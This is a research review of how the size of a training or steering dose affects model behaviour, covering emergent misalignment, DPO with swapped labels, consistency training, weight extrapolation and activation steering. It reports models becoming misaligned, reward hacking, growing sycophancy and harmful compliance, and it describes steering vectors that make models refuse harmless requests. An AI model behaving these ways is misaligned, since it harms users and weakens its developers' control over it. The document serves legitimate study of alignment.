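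Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code and copies of the same models on secure code. Each model then completed each of 240 neutral sentences three times, and a judge model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

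The researchers counted a model as emergently misaligned if the copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code. This comparison accounts for damage that any fine-tuning might cause. Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both runs, which used different random seeds. Three others met it in one run.

For each of the seven affected runs, the researchers looked for the last version saved during training that showed no significant gap, and measured how much of the insecure coding skill it had already learned.

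| Model and run | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

The average was 93%, and five of the seven runs kept at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly the whole task after a fifth of the training, and the remaining steps mostly made it behave worse outside the task. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore see emergent misalignment as a product of overtraining that early stopping can prevent. The best time to stop varied a lot, even between two runs of the same model, so a developer would have to test saved versions from every run.

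Calling these versions "safe" is generous, because the label covers any gap that the test could not distinguish from zero. One Llama run ended with a gap of 0.99 points and counted as unaffected because it just missed the cutoff for significance, while a Qwen run with a gap of 1.02 points counted as misaligned. Picking the latest version that passes also favours versions that passed by luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for DeepSeek-V3.1, where the final gaps were 3.1 and 4.4 points.

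The skill that early stopping preserved, writing insecure code, was itself harmful. A developer whose data accidentally contained insecure code would still end up with a model that writes it.

In Qwen3-235B, one of the two consistently affected models, early stopping may have hidden the problem more than it prevented it. When system prompts encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under a prompt that told the model to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code version (36%) than to the fully trained one (74%).

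Early stopping did not work on the same test when the models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and the last safe version of each had achieved, on average, only 39% of the eventual reduction in training loss. Many of the test sentences are about harm and safety, so bad medical advice is much closer to what the test measures than insecure code is.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not provide intermediate versions of a model, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment scores shrank by 76.5%. They tried only one lower rate, so the results don't show whether another would have closed the gap completely.

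Longer training doesn't always lead to emergent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and tested it at intervals with eight open-ended questions. The share of answers containing insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% by step 67. The share of misaligned answers never exceeded 0.75%, so longer training did not increase broad harm even though the model was learning the task.

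### Longer training towards harmful answers

Duration has a more direct effect when the training itself favours harmful answers. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) swapped the labels in preference pairs about harmlessness, so that DPO taught Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to prefer the worse response. Copies trained for 50, 150, 300, 600, 1,000 or 2,000 steps complied with an average of 26.6% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for models fine-tuned on the good responses.

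Compliance rose with each of the first four increases in training steps, then levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The rank correlation between steps and compliance was 0.986, but a rank correlation measures only how well the two orderings agree. With six doses, it is exactly 1 if every increase in dose raises the response, and 0.986 if two neighbouring doses tie and the rest are in order. The figure therefore adds nothing to the description of the curve, and it doesn't show whether the rise was straight or S-shaped.

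The plateau may also be specific to this experiment. Paul used only 200 preference pairs, eight per step, so 2,000 steps amounts to about 80 passes through the same data. The model may have had nothing more to learn from them.

When Paul instead swapped the labels on helpfulness pairs, compliance averaged 15.3% and showed no clear relationship with the number of steps (rank correlation 0.37). Compliance may be the wrong test for that training, since a model can become less helpful without becoming more willing to carry out harmful requests.

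### Other ways to measure the dose

Dose-response curves have different shapes when the horizontal axis is something other than training time, such as how openly harmful the training examples are. Drake and Eberstadt had four datasets rated for this and trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on each.

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
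| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Advice on extreme sports | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Misalignment rose and then fell as the examples became more explicit. Each figure comes from 1,600 answers, so sampling error can't explain the differences, but the experiment used a single random seed. The four datasets also cover different subjects, so the results are closer to a comparison of four separate treatments than to a dose-response curve.

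Drake and Eberstadt found another measure that ranked the datasets in the same order as their misalignment rates. They calculated a "persona direction", the difference between a model's average internal activations on misaligned and on aligned answers. They then measured how sensitive each finished model's training loss was to a shift along this direction. The values were 0.004 for code, 0.106 for sports, 0.130 for finance and 0.150 for medicine. Four datasets would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24, so this is a promising lead at best.

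Misalignment can fall as the capacity of the training method rises. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices, whose rank limits how complex the change can be. With insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it draws on a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. The pattern did not appear in the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment was low at every rank. More capacity does not always prevent misalignment, since training all the weights on bad medical advice produced the 21.7% in the table.

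Training loss may be a better axis than any of these. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen and Phi-4 models on several narrow datasets. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly in proportion to the drop in the logarithm of the loss. They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the data equally well but stayed better aligned. Some runs seemed to do so, but their advantage shrank as the researchers tested the models on more questions, which is consistent with noise.

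This seems to conflict with Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that most of the task comes before most of the harm. But Schreiber and Goldstein measured the task by how insecure the model's code was, and that score stops changing once nearly all the code is insecure. The loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident and matches the examples more closely. A developer who watches only the task score could conclude that training has finished while the model is still changing in ways that affect its other behaviour. (The two studies also used mostly different data, so the comparison is loose.)

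### Methods meant to improve a model

Harmful behaviour can also increase when the training data contains no deliberately bad examples. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar outputs when the wording of a prompt or the method of sampling changes. It usually needs no human labels, because the model learns from its own answers. If those answers are already consistently bad, the training can reinforce them.

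In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven kinds of consistency training to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave, and recorded how often the misbehaviour decreased.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it decreased |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
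| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 25% |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives because it is uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, whereas reward hacking took many forms. Sycophancy rose mainly in base models, by about 20 points on average for Llama 3.1, and barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions. Earlier work found that consistency training can reduce sycophancy in models that start out well behaved, so the direction of the effect depends on how the model behaved before training.

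Several of the methods generate multiple candidate answers and train on the highest-scoring one, so more candidates should mean a larger dose, as in best-of-n sampling. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be misaligned, adding candidates can only increase misalignment in the selected answer, and if they are less likely to be misaligned, it can only reduce it. But when they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates on a reward-hacking Llama model, reward hacking rose and fell as the number of candidates increased. Using a single candidate, which involves no selection, worked best or nearly best. It cut reward hacking by 22 points under one method and 17 under another, while a third method increased reward hacking with two or four candidates.

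The scores were nearly unrelated to misbehaviour. In one test, the share of misaligned answers stayed between 47% and 56% across all score deciles. The number of candidates was therefore a poor measure of dose, and most of the improvement probably came from training on the model's own answers. Simple training on one answer per prompt also reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs. It did not increase sycophancy, so selecting or revising the answers does seem to matter for sycophancy. Results varied so much between runs that some of the rises and falls in the sweep may be noise.

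Harmful compliance changed along with the targeted misbehaviour. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, with increases in 489 of 494 runs.

A more direct attempt at prevention backfired in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. While training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, they steered its activations away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from 24.0% without steering to 37.8% with moderate steering and 51.2% with strong steering, but fell to 15.5% when they steered in a random direction instead. Two more training seeds gave similar results for strong steering. Training probably compensated for the steering by pushing the model harder towards the behaviour. However, removing the persona direction during training reduced misalignment in a larger model trained on insecure code.

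### The share of aligned agents in a group

*Alignment Backfire*, the group study with the "no safe dose" claim, aligned agents with a prompt rather than by training them. Fukui (2026) explains in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, another version of the paper, that an aligned agent was one that received a safety prompt. The prompt contained instructions to refuse to take part in harm and to protect vulnerable people. Ten agents lived in a fictional residential facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive.

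The index of "collective pathology" adds the standardized scores for private monologue and sexual content, then subtracts the standardized score for protective language. Software counted monologue by its formatting, and sexual content and protective language by keywords. The first study ran 15 simulations for each share in English and in Japanese.

| Agents with the safety prompt | Index in English | Index in Japanese |
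|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.27 | −0.52 |
| 20% | 0.32 | −0.34 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | −0.39 | 0.25 |
| 100% | −1.22 | 1.00 |

Neither curve departed significantly from a straight line, but the two sloped in opposite directions. The index improved in English with each increase in the share of aligned agents and was best at the largest dose, so a straight line does not imply that every dose is harmful.

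The rise in Japanese is less alarming than the name of the index suggests. The score goes up when agents think to themselves more often, even if they behave well. When the authority figure tried to enforce silence, the refusal rate in Japanese groups was 52% if no agent had a safety prompt and 74% if every agent had one. Fukui argues that these refusals were ineffective because they appealed to group harmony and did not confront anyone in particular. That may be true, but the index does not measure the quality of refusals. When Fukui repeated the experiment with three different models, the improvement in English appeared generally, while the deterioration in Japanese depended on the model.

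### Response length and single scores

Some findings about emergent misalignment come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on alternating rounds of risky and safe financial advice. The first round of risky advice caused misalignment, and 40 safe examples were enough to reverse it. A second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back, so the safe examples seemed to give lasting protection.

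The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. The original misalignment was still there, so the length difference doesn't explain it, but the claim that it is quick and easy to reverse no longer holds.

Length and style are most likely to distort comparisons between datasets, such as the curve for explicit harm. They are less likely to distort curves for training steps, learning rate or LoRA rank, where the data stay the same, but they still can. For example, a model may learn to write shorter answers as training continues, and a judge may score short answers differently. Comparing each model with a copy trained on good answers to the same prompts helps, provided the good and bad answers have similar lengths.

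Another objection is to using one number for all misaligned behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the misalignment rate was 20% on the original eight test questions, which Betley and colleagues had selected for interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a larger test that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets.

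The rate on the original eight questions tracked the average change across the eight behaviours fairly well (rank correlation 0.84), so it remains useful as a rough measure of how much a model has changed. But it did not show what kind of change occurred. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions but still became more discriminatory. A flat curve based on these questions, such as Drake and Eberstadt's, could hide a similar change.

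The larger test also casts doubt on the importance of model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relationship with size, and their most affected model had 14 billion parameters. They used many kinds of data besides insecure code and trained each combination only once. Size may therefore still matter for insecure code, but developers have no good reason to assume that a small model is safe.

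Schreiber and Goldstein found that harm often appears after the model has learned the task. This holds for insecure code and for their alignment score, though the evidence comes from seven runs, and it does not hold for every behaviour. In the affected run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the alignment score showed no significant problem until after step 36, when the model had learned 99% of the task. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the last safe version was from step 3, when the model had learned 6% of the task.

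## Changing the strength after training

Each point on the curves so far needed a separate training run, or at least a separate saved version of the model. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) needed about 336 GPU-hours to align an image generator at one value of β, so their six values took about 2,000. A developer can instead train once and vary the strength afterwards by changing the finished weights, the output scores or the internal activations. Each further point then requires only the computation to generate and score responses. The curve can have twenty points instead of three, and random differences between training runs can't distort its shape because all the points come from the same run.

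### Extrapolating the weights

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start from two sets of weights, the reference model's and those of the same model after DPO or RLHF. Their method, ExPO, continues along the line from one to the other:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}+\alpha\,\Delta\theta,\qquad \Delta\theta=\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

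An extrapolation factor of α = 0 gives the trained model, and α = 0.5 goes 50% further from the reference model. Values between −1 and 0 give weaker doses, and −1 gives the reference model. Researchers had already blended models in this weaker range and usually got performance between that of the two originals.

The argument for going further uses a first-order approximation. If Ω measures how good the model is, then for a small step

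$$\Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{trained}})+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_{\mathrm{trained}})\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The step helps if quality is still rising along the line at the trained model. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be common, because the KL penalty limits training and the reward signal is sparse and noisy. They also assume that quality rises along the whole line from the reference model to the trained one. This assumption may not hold, because training follows a curved path, and quality can rise at every step of that path without rising along the straight line between its ends.

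Close to the reference model, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance along a line, so $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the measure used in the reward curves described earlier, grows in proportion to $1+\alpha$. Setting α to 0.5 makes $d$ 1.5 times as large and the divergence 2.25 times as large. If quality rises and then falls with $d$, extrapolation helps a model whose training stopped before the peak and harms one whose training stopped after it.

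Zheng and colleagues tried ExPO on twelve open chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They chose α for each model from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, using a reward model that was not used in the original training. All twelve improved on AlpacaEval 2 and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10. Six of the models illustrate the range of gains.

| Model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | MT-Bench |
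|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 1.8B | 3.8% → 5.2% | 4.0% → 4.3% | 5.17 → 5.26 |
| InternLM2 7B | 20.5% → 28.1% | 18.3% → 22.7% | 7.14 → 7.80 |
| InternLM2 20B | 36.1% → 46.2% | 24.9% → 27.2% | 8.13 → 8.26 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 10.2% → 11.1% | 13.2% → 14.0% | 7.02 → 7.06 |
| Llama 3 8B, iterative DPO | 29.2% → 32.7% | 36.0% → 37.8% | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| Tulu 2 70B | 15.4% → 23.0% | 21.2% → 25.7% | 7.79 → 8.03 |

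Across all twelve, the plain win rate rose by an average of 4.4 points, but the length-corrected win rate rose by only 2.1. About half of the apparent improvement was therefore associated with longer answers.

The researchers also ran six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and truthfulness, and average scores rose slightly for most models. None of these benchmarks measures harmful compliance or over-refusal. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use α as a safety setting, because extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in training, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests.

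### Less data and a longer step

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained one reference model with DPO on different fractions of 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each resulting model with the best α they found. The reference model's length-corrected win rate was 8.7%.

| Share of data | After DPO | After extrapolation | Gain from extrapolation ÷ gain from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
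| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 14 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 3.5 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.0 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.3 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

A model trained on a fifth of the data and then extrapolated beat the model trained on all of it, 21.3% to 17.3%. Extrapolating the fully trained model too reduces the difference to only about one point. The model trained on 40% of the data did much worse than the models trained on the next smaller and next larger amounts. With only one model per data size, the exact ranking is therefore not very reliable.

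The last column tests the first-order argument. If quality rose in a straight line, extrapolating by α would add α times the gain from training. The gains in the first three rows would then require values of α between 2 and 14, which are not small steps. Either the best α was large or quality rose faster beyond the trained model than before it, and the first-order argument covers neither case.

As α increased, the reward model's score rose to a peak and then fell. The highest peak, 6.08, came from the model trained on 20% of the data, compared with 5.82 for 10% and 4.79 for 5%. Zheng and colleagues think the smallest datasets gave an inaccurate direction, while larger ones taught the model a shortcut. The preferred responses in the data were longer on average than the rejected ones (319 tokens against 277), so a model can lower its loss by writing more. With 40% of the data, even a very small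 α made answers much longer without a lasting improvement in score.

Raising the learning rate or training for more epochs on the same 20% of the data increased the score before extrapolation (α = 0) somewhat, but the best score after extrapolation was lower than with the default settings. A model that scores higher before extrapolation can therefore be a worse starting point for it.

Not every pair of models defines a useful line. The researchers tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 on four other combinations:

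- Extrapolating from a base model through its instruction-tuned version made the responses worse.
- Two instruction-tuned Mistral models that came from different base models collapsed easily.
- Two versions of OpenChat with the same base did not benefit.
- Neither did two versions of Google's Gemma chat model.

In the last two cases, a likely reason is that the newer version did not start from the older one's weights. Quality may then peak between the two models and already be falling at the newer one, even if the newer one is better than the older one. To plot an extrapolation curve, a developer needs the checkpoint from which alignment training began, but many companies publish only the final model.

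### Imitating a different KL coefficient

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, mix the outputs of the two models instead of their weights. Their starting point is the closed-form optimum of RLHF, in which the ratio $\pi_\beta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising this ratio to a power λ multiplies the exponent by λ, so

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\lambda}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)/\beta}\propto\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y|x)$$

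This is the model that training would have reached at β/λ, and it can be computed without the reward. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained model, and 2 imitates training at half the β. In the earlier refusal example, λ = 4 turns the model for β = 1 into the model for β = 0.25.

Using the formula exactly would require a sum over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead apply it to one token at a time. If $h$ stands for a model's raw scores for the next token, the mixture is

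$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\,h_{\mathrm{trained}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Both models have to run, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, but a service could set λ separately for each user or task.

The approximation is inexact because it doesn't account for what comes after each token. Suppose a response can open with A or B, and the reference model picks each half the time. A always leads to an ordinary answer. B leads to an excellent answer one time in ten and otherwise to an ordinary one. Training rewards an excellent answer enough to multiply its odds against an ordinary answer by 11. The table gives the probability of opening with B.

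| λ | Exact mixture | One token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 59% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 93% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 94% |

At λ = 2, a model that opens with B nearly always continues to the excellent answer, so B is a much better opening than at λ = 1. The token-level method does not account for this because it extrapolates only from how often the two existing models open with B. The two columns agree at λ = 0 and λ = 1, where the mixture is one of the existing models.

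Liu and colleagues compared the method with retraining. They trained a T5 model to summarize Reddit posts at β = 0.1, then used the method to imitate training at β values from 0.2 down to 0.01 (λ from 0.5 to 10). When Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of 1,000 posts, the imitations and the retrained models had similar win rates against the starting model, even above λ = 1. Both sets of results showed that the original β was too high. They also measured how often each model gave a higher average log-probability to the summary people preferred. On this measure, the gap between imitation and retraining widened as λ rose.

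For Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter chat model trained at β = 0.1, the curve was almost flat near the trained dose. Its MT-Bench score was close to its best at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5. To check this, the researchers retrained the model at β = 0.2, and it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. The weaker dose also preserved more of the model's mathematical ability.

ExPO's result for Zephyr fits this curve. If a model's output scores changed in exact proportion to its weights, extrapolating the weights by α would be the same as setting λ to $1+\alpha$. The α grid from 0.1 to 0.5 would then correspond to dividing β by 1.1 to 1.5. For Zephyr, this range is just past a nearly flat peak, and ExPO added only 0.04 points on MT-Bench. The methods match only approximately, though, and Liu and colleagues got worse results from mixing weights than from mixing outputs.

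Their only safety example is a request for instructions to make a fake credit card. The model gave instructions at λ = 0. At λ = 1/6 it disapproved of crime but offered a general overview, and at λ = 1 it advised against the idea. At λ = 10 it refused, but its words had begun to run together. A single prompt can't establish a dose-response curve for harmful compliance, but this one suggests that coherence should be plotted separately against λ.

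### A check on image generators

Manujith and colleagues adapted the method to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise in many small steps. They mix the two models' predictions at each step, so the approximation is again local. They aligned the image generator SDXL from scratch at six values of β from 500 to 10,000, then used each of the six resulting models to approximate the others on 500 prompts. They compared the results using three automatic scores: PickScore and HPS, which predict human preferences, and CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt.

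For λ up to 1, the average errors were 0.15% of the mean score on PickScore, 0.27% on HPS and 0.43% on CLIP. The scores hardly depend on β, so these low errors are less impressive than they seem. The table gives PickScore results for imitations based on the model aligned at β = 2,000, which scored 0.2313.

| Target β | λ | Retrained model | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |
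| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |

In the first three rows, the average error is 0.10%. Ignoring β and guessing 0.2313 every time would have given an average error of 0.12%, so these rows barely distinguish the method from a constant guess. The last two rows are more informative. At λ = 2, the imitation lost quality that the retrained model kept. At λ = 4, it correctly predicted a decline but overestimated its size by 75%. A developer who relied on the imitation would have stopped at too small a dose, which is safer than choosing one that is too large.

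The method seems more useful in the other direction. The model aligned at β = 500 produced images that showed signs of reward hacking. In the researchers' examples, applying a λ of 0.25 to this model recovered much of the detail and style of the β = 2,000 model.

### Steering and its cost

In activation steering, the dose is the steering strength $s$, which multiplies the vector added to the model's activations. Researchers usually build this vector by taking the average activations on texts with some quality and subtracting the average on texts without it.

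Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived limits on what steering gains and costs. (This is a different Wolf from the one who studied iterated RLHF.) Let $p$ be the probability of an aligned answer and $p_0$ its value without steering. Their first theorem is equivalent to

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\ \ge\ \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+2ks$$

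The constant $k$ depends on how well the vector separates aligned answers from misaligned ones. The right-hand side, which is a lower limit on $p$, has the same form as the formula for refusals under a KL penalty, with $s$ in place of 1/β. This limit rises linearly with $s$ near $s=0$.

The second theorem limits the probability of a correct answer to a question unrelated to the steering. If that probability starts at $P_0$, then with high probability

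$$P(s)\ \le\ \frac{P_0}{P_0+(1-P_0)\,A\,\big(1+\tfrac12K^2s^2\big)}$$

where $K$ reflects how much noise steering adds and $A$ how tight the limit is. This ceiling falls with the square of $s$ near zero.

The theorems rest on three assumptions. The change in the last layer must be proportional to $s$. It must push aligned answers above misaligned ones by some minimum margin, although a weaker version of the theorem allows a few unlikely exceptions. For unrelated questions, the change must be random, as likely to favour the right answer as a wrong one. In Llama 2 models with 13 billion parameters, the first and third assumptions held roughly at small strengths. The second held on average, but the measured separation implied a $k$ of 0.1 to 0.4, while fitting the actual curves required 0.5 to 3. The theorem therefore predicts the shape of the alignment curve better than its steepness.

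The ceiling on helpfulness is also quite loose. Wolf and colleagues found $A$ to be at most 0.5, which puts the ceiling above the true starting value. With their fitted values of $K$, from 0.33 to 0.66, the ceiling doesn't drop below $P_0$ until $s$ reaches at least 2 to 4. Up to that point, the theorem is compatible with no loss of helpfulness.

A simpler argument explains why the loss should start out quadratic. On a question with two possible answers, suppose steering adds random noise with variance $vs^2$ to the difference between their scores. The noise is as likely to help as to hurt, so the linear effects cancel on average. What remains is

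$$\tfrac12\,v\,s^2\,P_0(1-P_0)(1-2P_0)$$

This is negative if the model is usually right and positive if it is usually wrong. Steering should therefore do the most visible damage to what the model already does well.

Wolf and colleagues steered the base Llama 2 model towards harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat model towards harmful and racist ones. At $s=2.5$, behaviour shifted clearly in the intended direction, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions about law, genetics and computer science fell moderately. They did not measure over-refusal, the most obvious possible side effect of steering towards harmlessness.

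Part of the straight rise in their curve for harmful requests comes from averaging. The model always output its most likely token, so its response to each request switched from one behaviour to the other at a single strength. That strength varied between requests, so averaging over 100 of them produced a gradual slope.

### The best strength

If the benefit of steering is $gs$ and the cost is $cs^2$, the net benefit $gs-cs^2$ has the slope $g-2cs$. The best strength is where the slope is zero:

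$$s=\frac{g}{2c},\qquad \text{net benefit}=\frac{g^2}{4c}$$

This is the same parabola as the best-of-n reward curve. Under these assumptions, a little steering always does more good than harm, because the harm near zero is negligible compared with the benefit. The best strength also depends on how the developer values the two responses, and it doubles if the developer cares twice as much about alignment.

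The formula is reliable only when the strength it gives is small. Take a model that gives an aligned answer 25% of the time, and let steering raise the log-odds by 1 per unit of $s$. The initial slope is then $g=0.25\times0.75=0.19$. Let the accuracy-loss coefficient be $c=0.013$, which is about what the second formula gives for $P_0=0.8$, $K=0.4$ and $A=1$. The formula then gives a best strength of $s=7.2$, where the predicted loss is 67 percentage points of accuracy. But on the full logistic curve, 90% of answers are already aligned at $s=3.3$, and steering beyond that strength loses more accuracy than it gains in alignment. The linear approximation gives more than twice the right strength because it assumes that alignment keeps improving at the initial rate.

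### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out the whole curve for a simplified language model. In their model, every concept is a separate set of tokens, each context involves only one concept, and training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly. Let $M(z)$ be the average log-probability of token $z$ in contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. Steering then changes the probabilities to

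$$p_s(z)\propto p_0(z)\,e^{sM(z)}$$

This is again the RLHF solution, with $M$ as the reward and $s$ as 1/β. Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{ds}\log p_s(z)=M(z)-\mathbb{E}_s[M]$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. But the average rises with $s$, because steering moves probability towards tokens with high $M$. Eventually the average exceeds the $M$ of every token except those with the highest $M$, and a token loses probability once the average is above its $M$.

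Suppose three tokens have $M$ values of 0, 1 and 2 and start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The middle token's probability rises to 32% at $s=2.25$ and then falls towards zero. If the vector represents joy, that token might be a suitable word such as "pleased" that is eventually replaced by "ecstatic". The combined probability of the tokens in the target concept keeps rising and follows an S-shaped curve. Tokens outside the concept peak earlier than those inside it. Where the peaks occur also depends on the prompt, so no single strength is ideal for every request.

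The same formula shows that the frequency of a response can rise and then fall as the dose increases, even when the reward is perfect. Under RLHF, a good but not ideal response becomes more common as β decreases, until better responses displace it. A rise and fall in the frequency of one behaviour is therefore not enough to diagnose overoptimization.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculated how steering affects general text prediction. At small strengths, the loss rises with $s^2$ because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. In real models, the loss then levels off because a normalization step before the output keeps the activations at a fixed scale. At extreme strengths, the output therefore depends only on the steering vector and not on the prompt.

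They tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, lying, sycophancy and medicine. Individual tokens showed the expected humps, and the loss was U-shaped around zero with flat ends. How often a concept appeared in whole responses mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but sometimes deviated from it when punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the text degenerated.

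### Steering towards refusal

Refusal was not one of those twelve concepts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* studies it using 11 steering vectors, each from a different kind of refusal, such as refusing to assist with crime, declining to give professional advice or saying a request is incomplete. The vectors point in clearly different directions, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction).

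The researchers steered three models of seven to nine billion parameters with each vector. As the strength rose, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts increased together until both approached 100%. The vectors for incomplete or unsupported requests needed slightly more strength to reach that level. At the strengths reported in detail, the two refusal rates were within seven percentage points of each other in all 33 combinations of model and vector. The style of refusal varied by vector. Some vectors made the model cite its policies, and others made it point out that it isn't human or complain of missing information.

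In the threshold model of refusals, steering changed the threshold without improving δ, the separation between harmful and harmless prompts. The test set exaggerates this somewhat, because the researchers built it so that each unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, which makes δ zero from the start. On a more typical mix, moderate steering would probably stop many harmful responses before it affected most harmless requests. Still, the vectors didn't improve the separation on this test set, even though there was room to.

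The steering strengths were 100 for Gemma 2, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama 3. The vectors all had length one, so these numbers reflect the scale of each model's activations more than the size of the dose. Like β, steering strength can be compared only within one model and setup.

### Three response types in a 35-billion-parameter model

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a larger Qwen model while it worked as an agent with tools such as web search and code execution. Each condition covered 50 tasks. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user, and it made no tool calls in 38% of tasks. Yap built vectors for five traits, tested them mostly at strengths of 1, 2 and 3, and sorted the dose-response curves into three types.

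| Type | Traits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted U | Autonomy, deference | The effect grew with strength, then output collapsed |
| Phase transition | Eagerness to use tools | Behaviour got worse at 2, then changed abruptly at 3 |
| Pure suppression | Persistence, risk calibration | The model asked less often but did nothing else instead |

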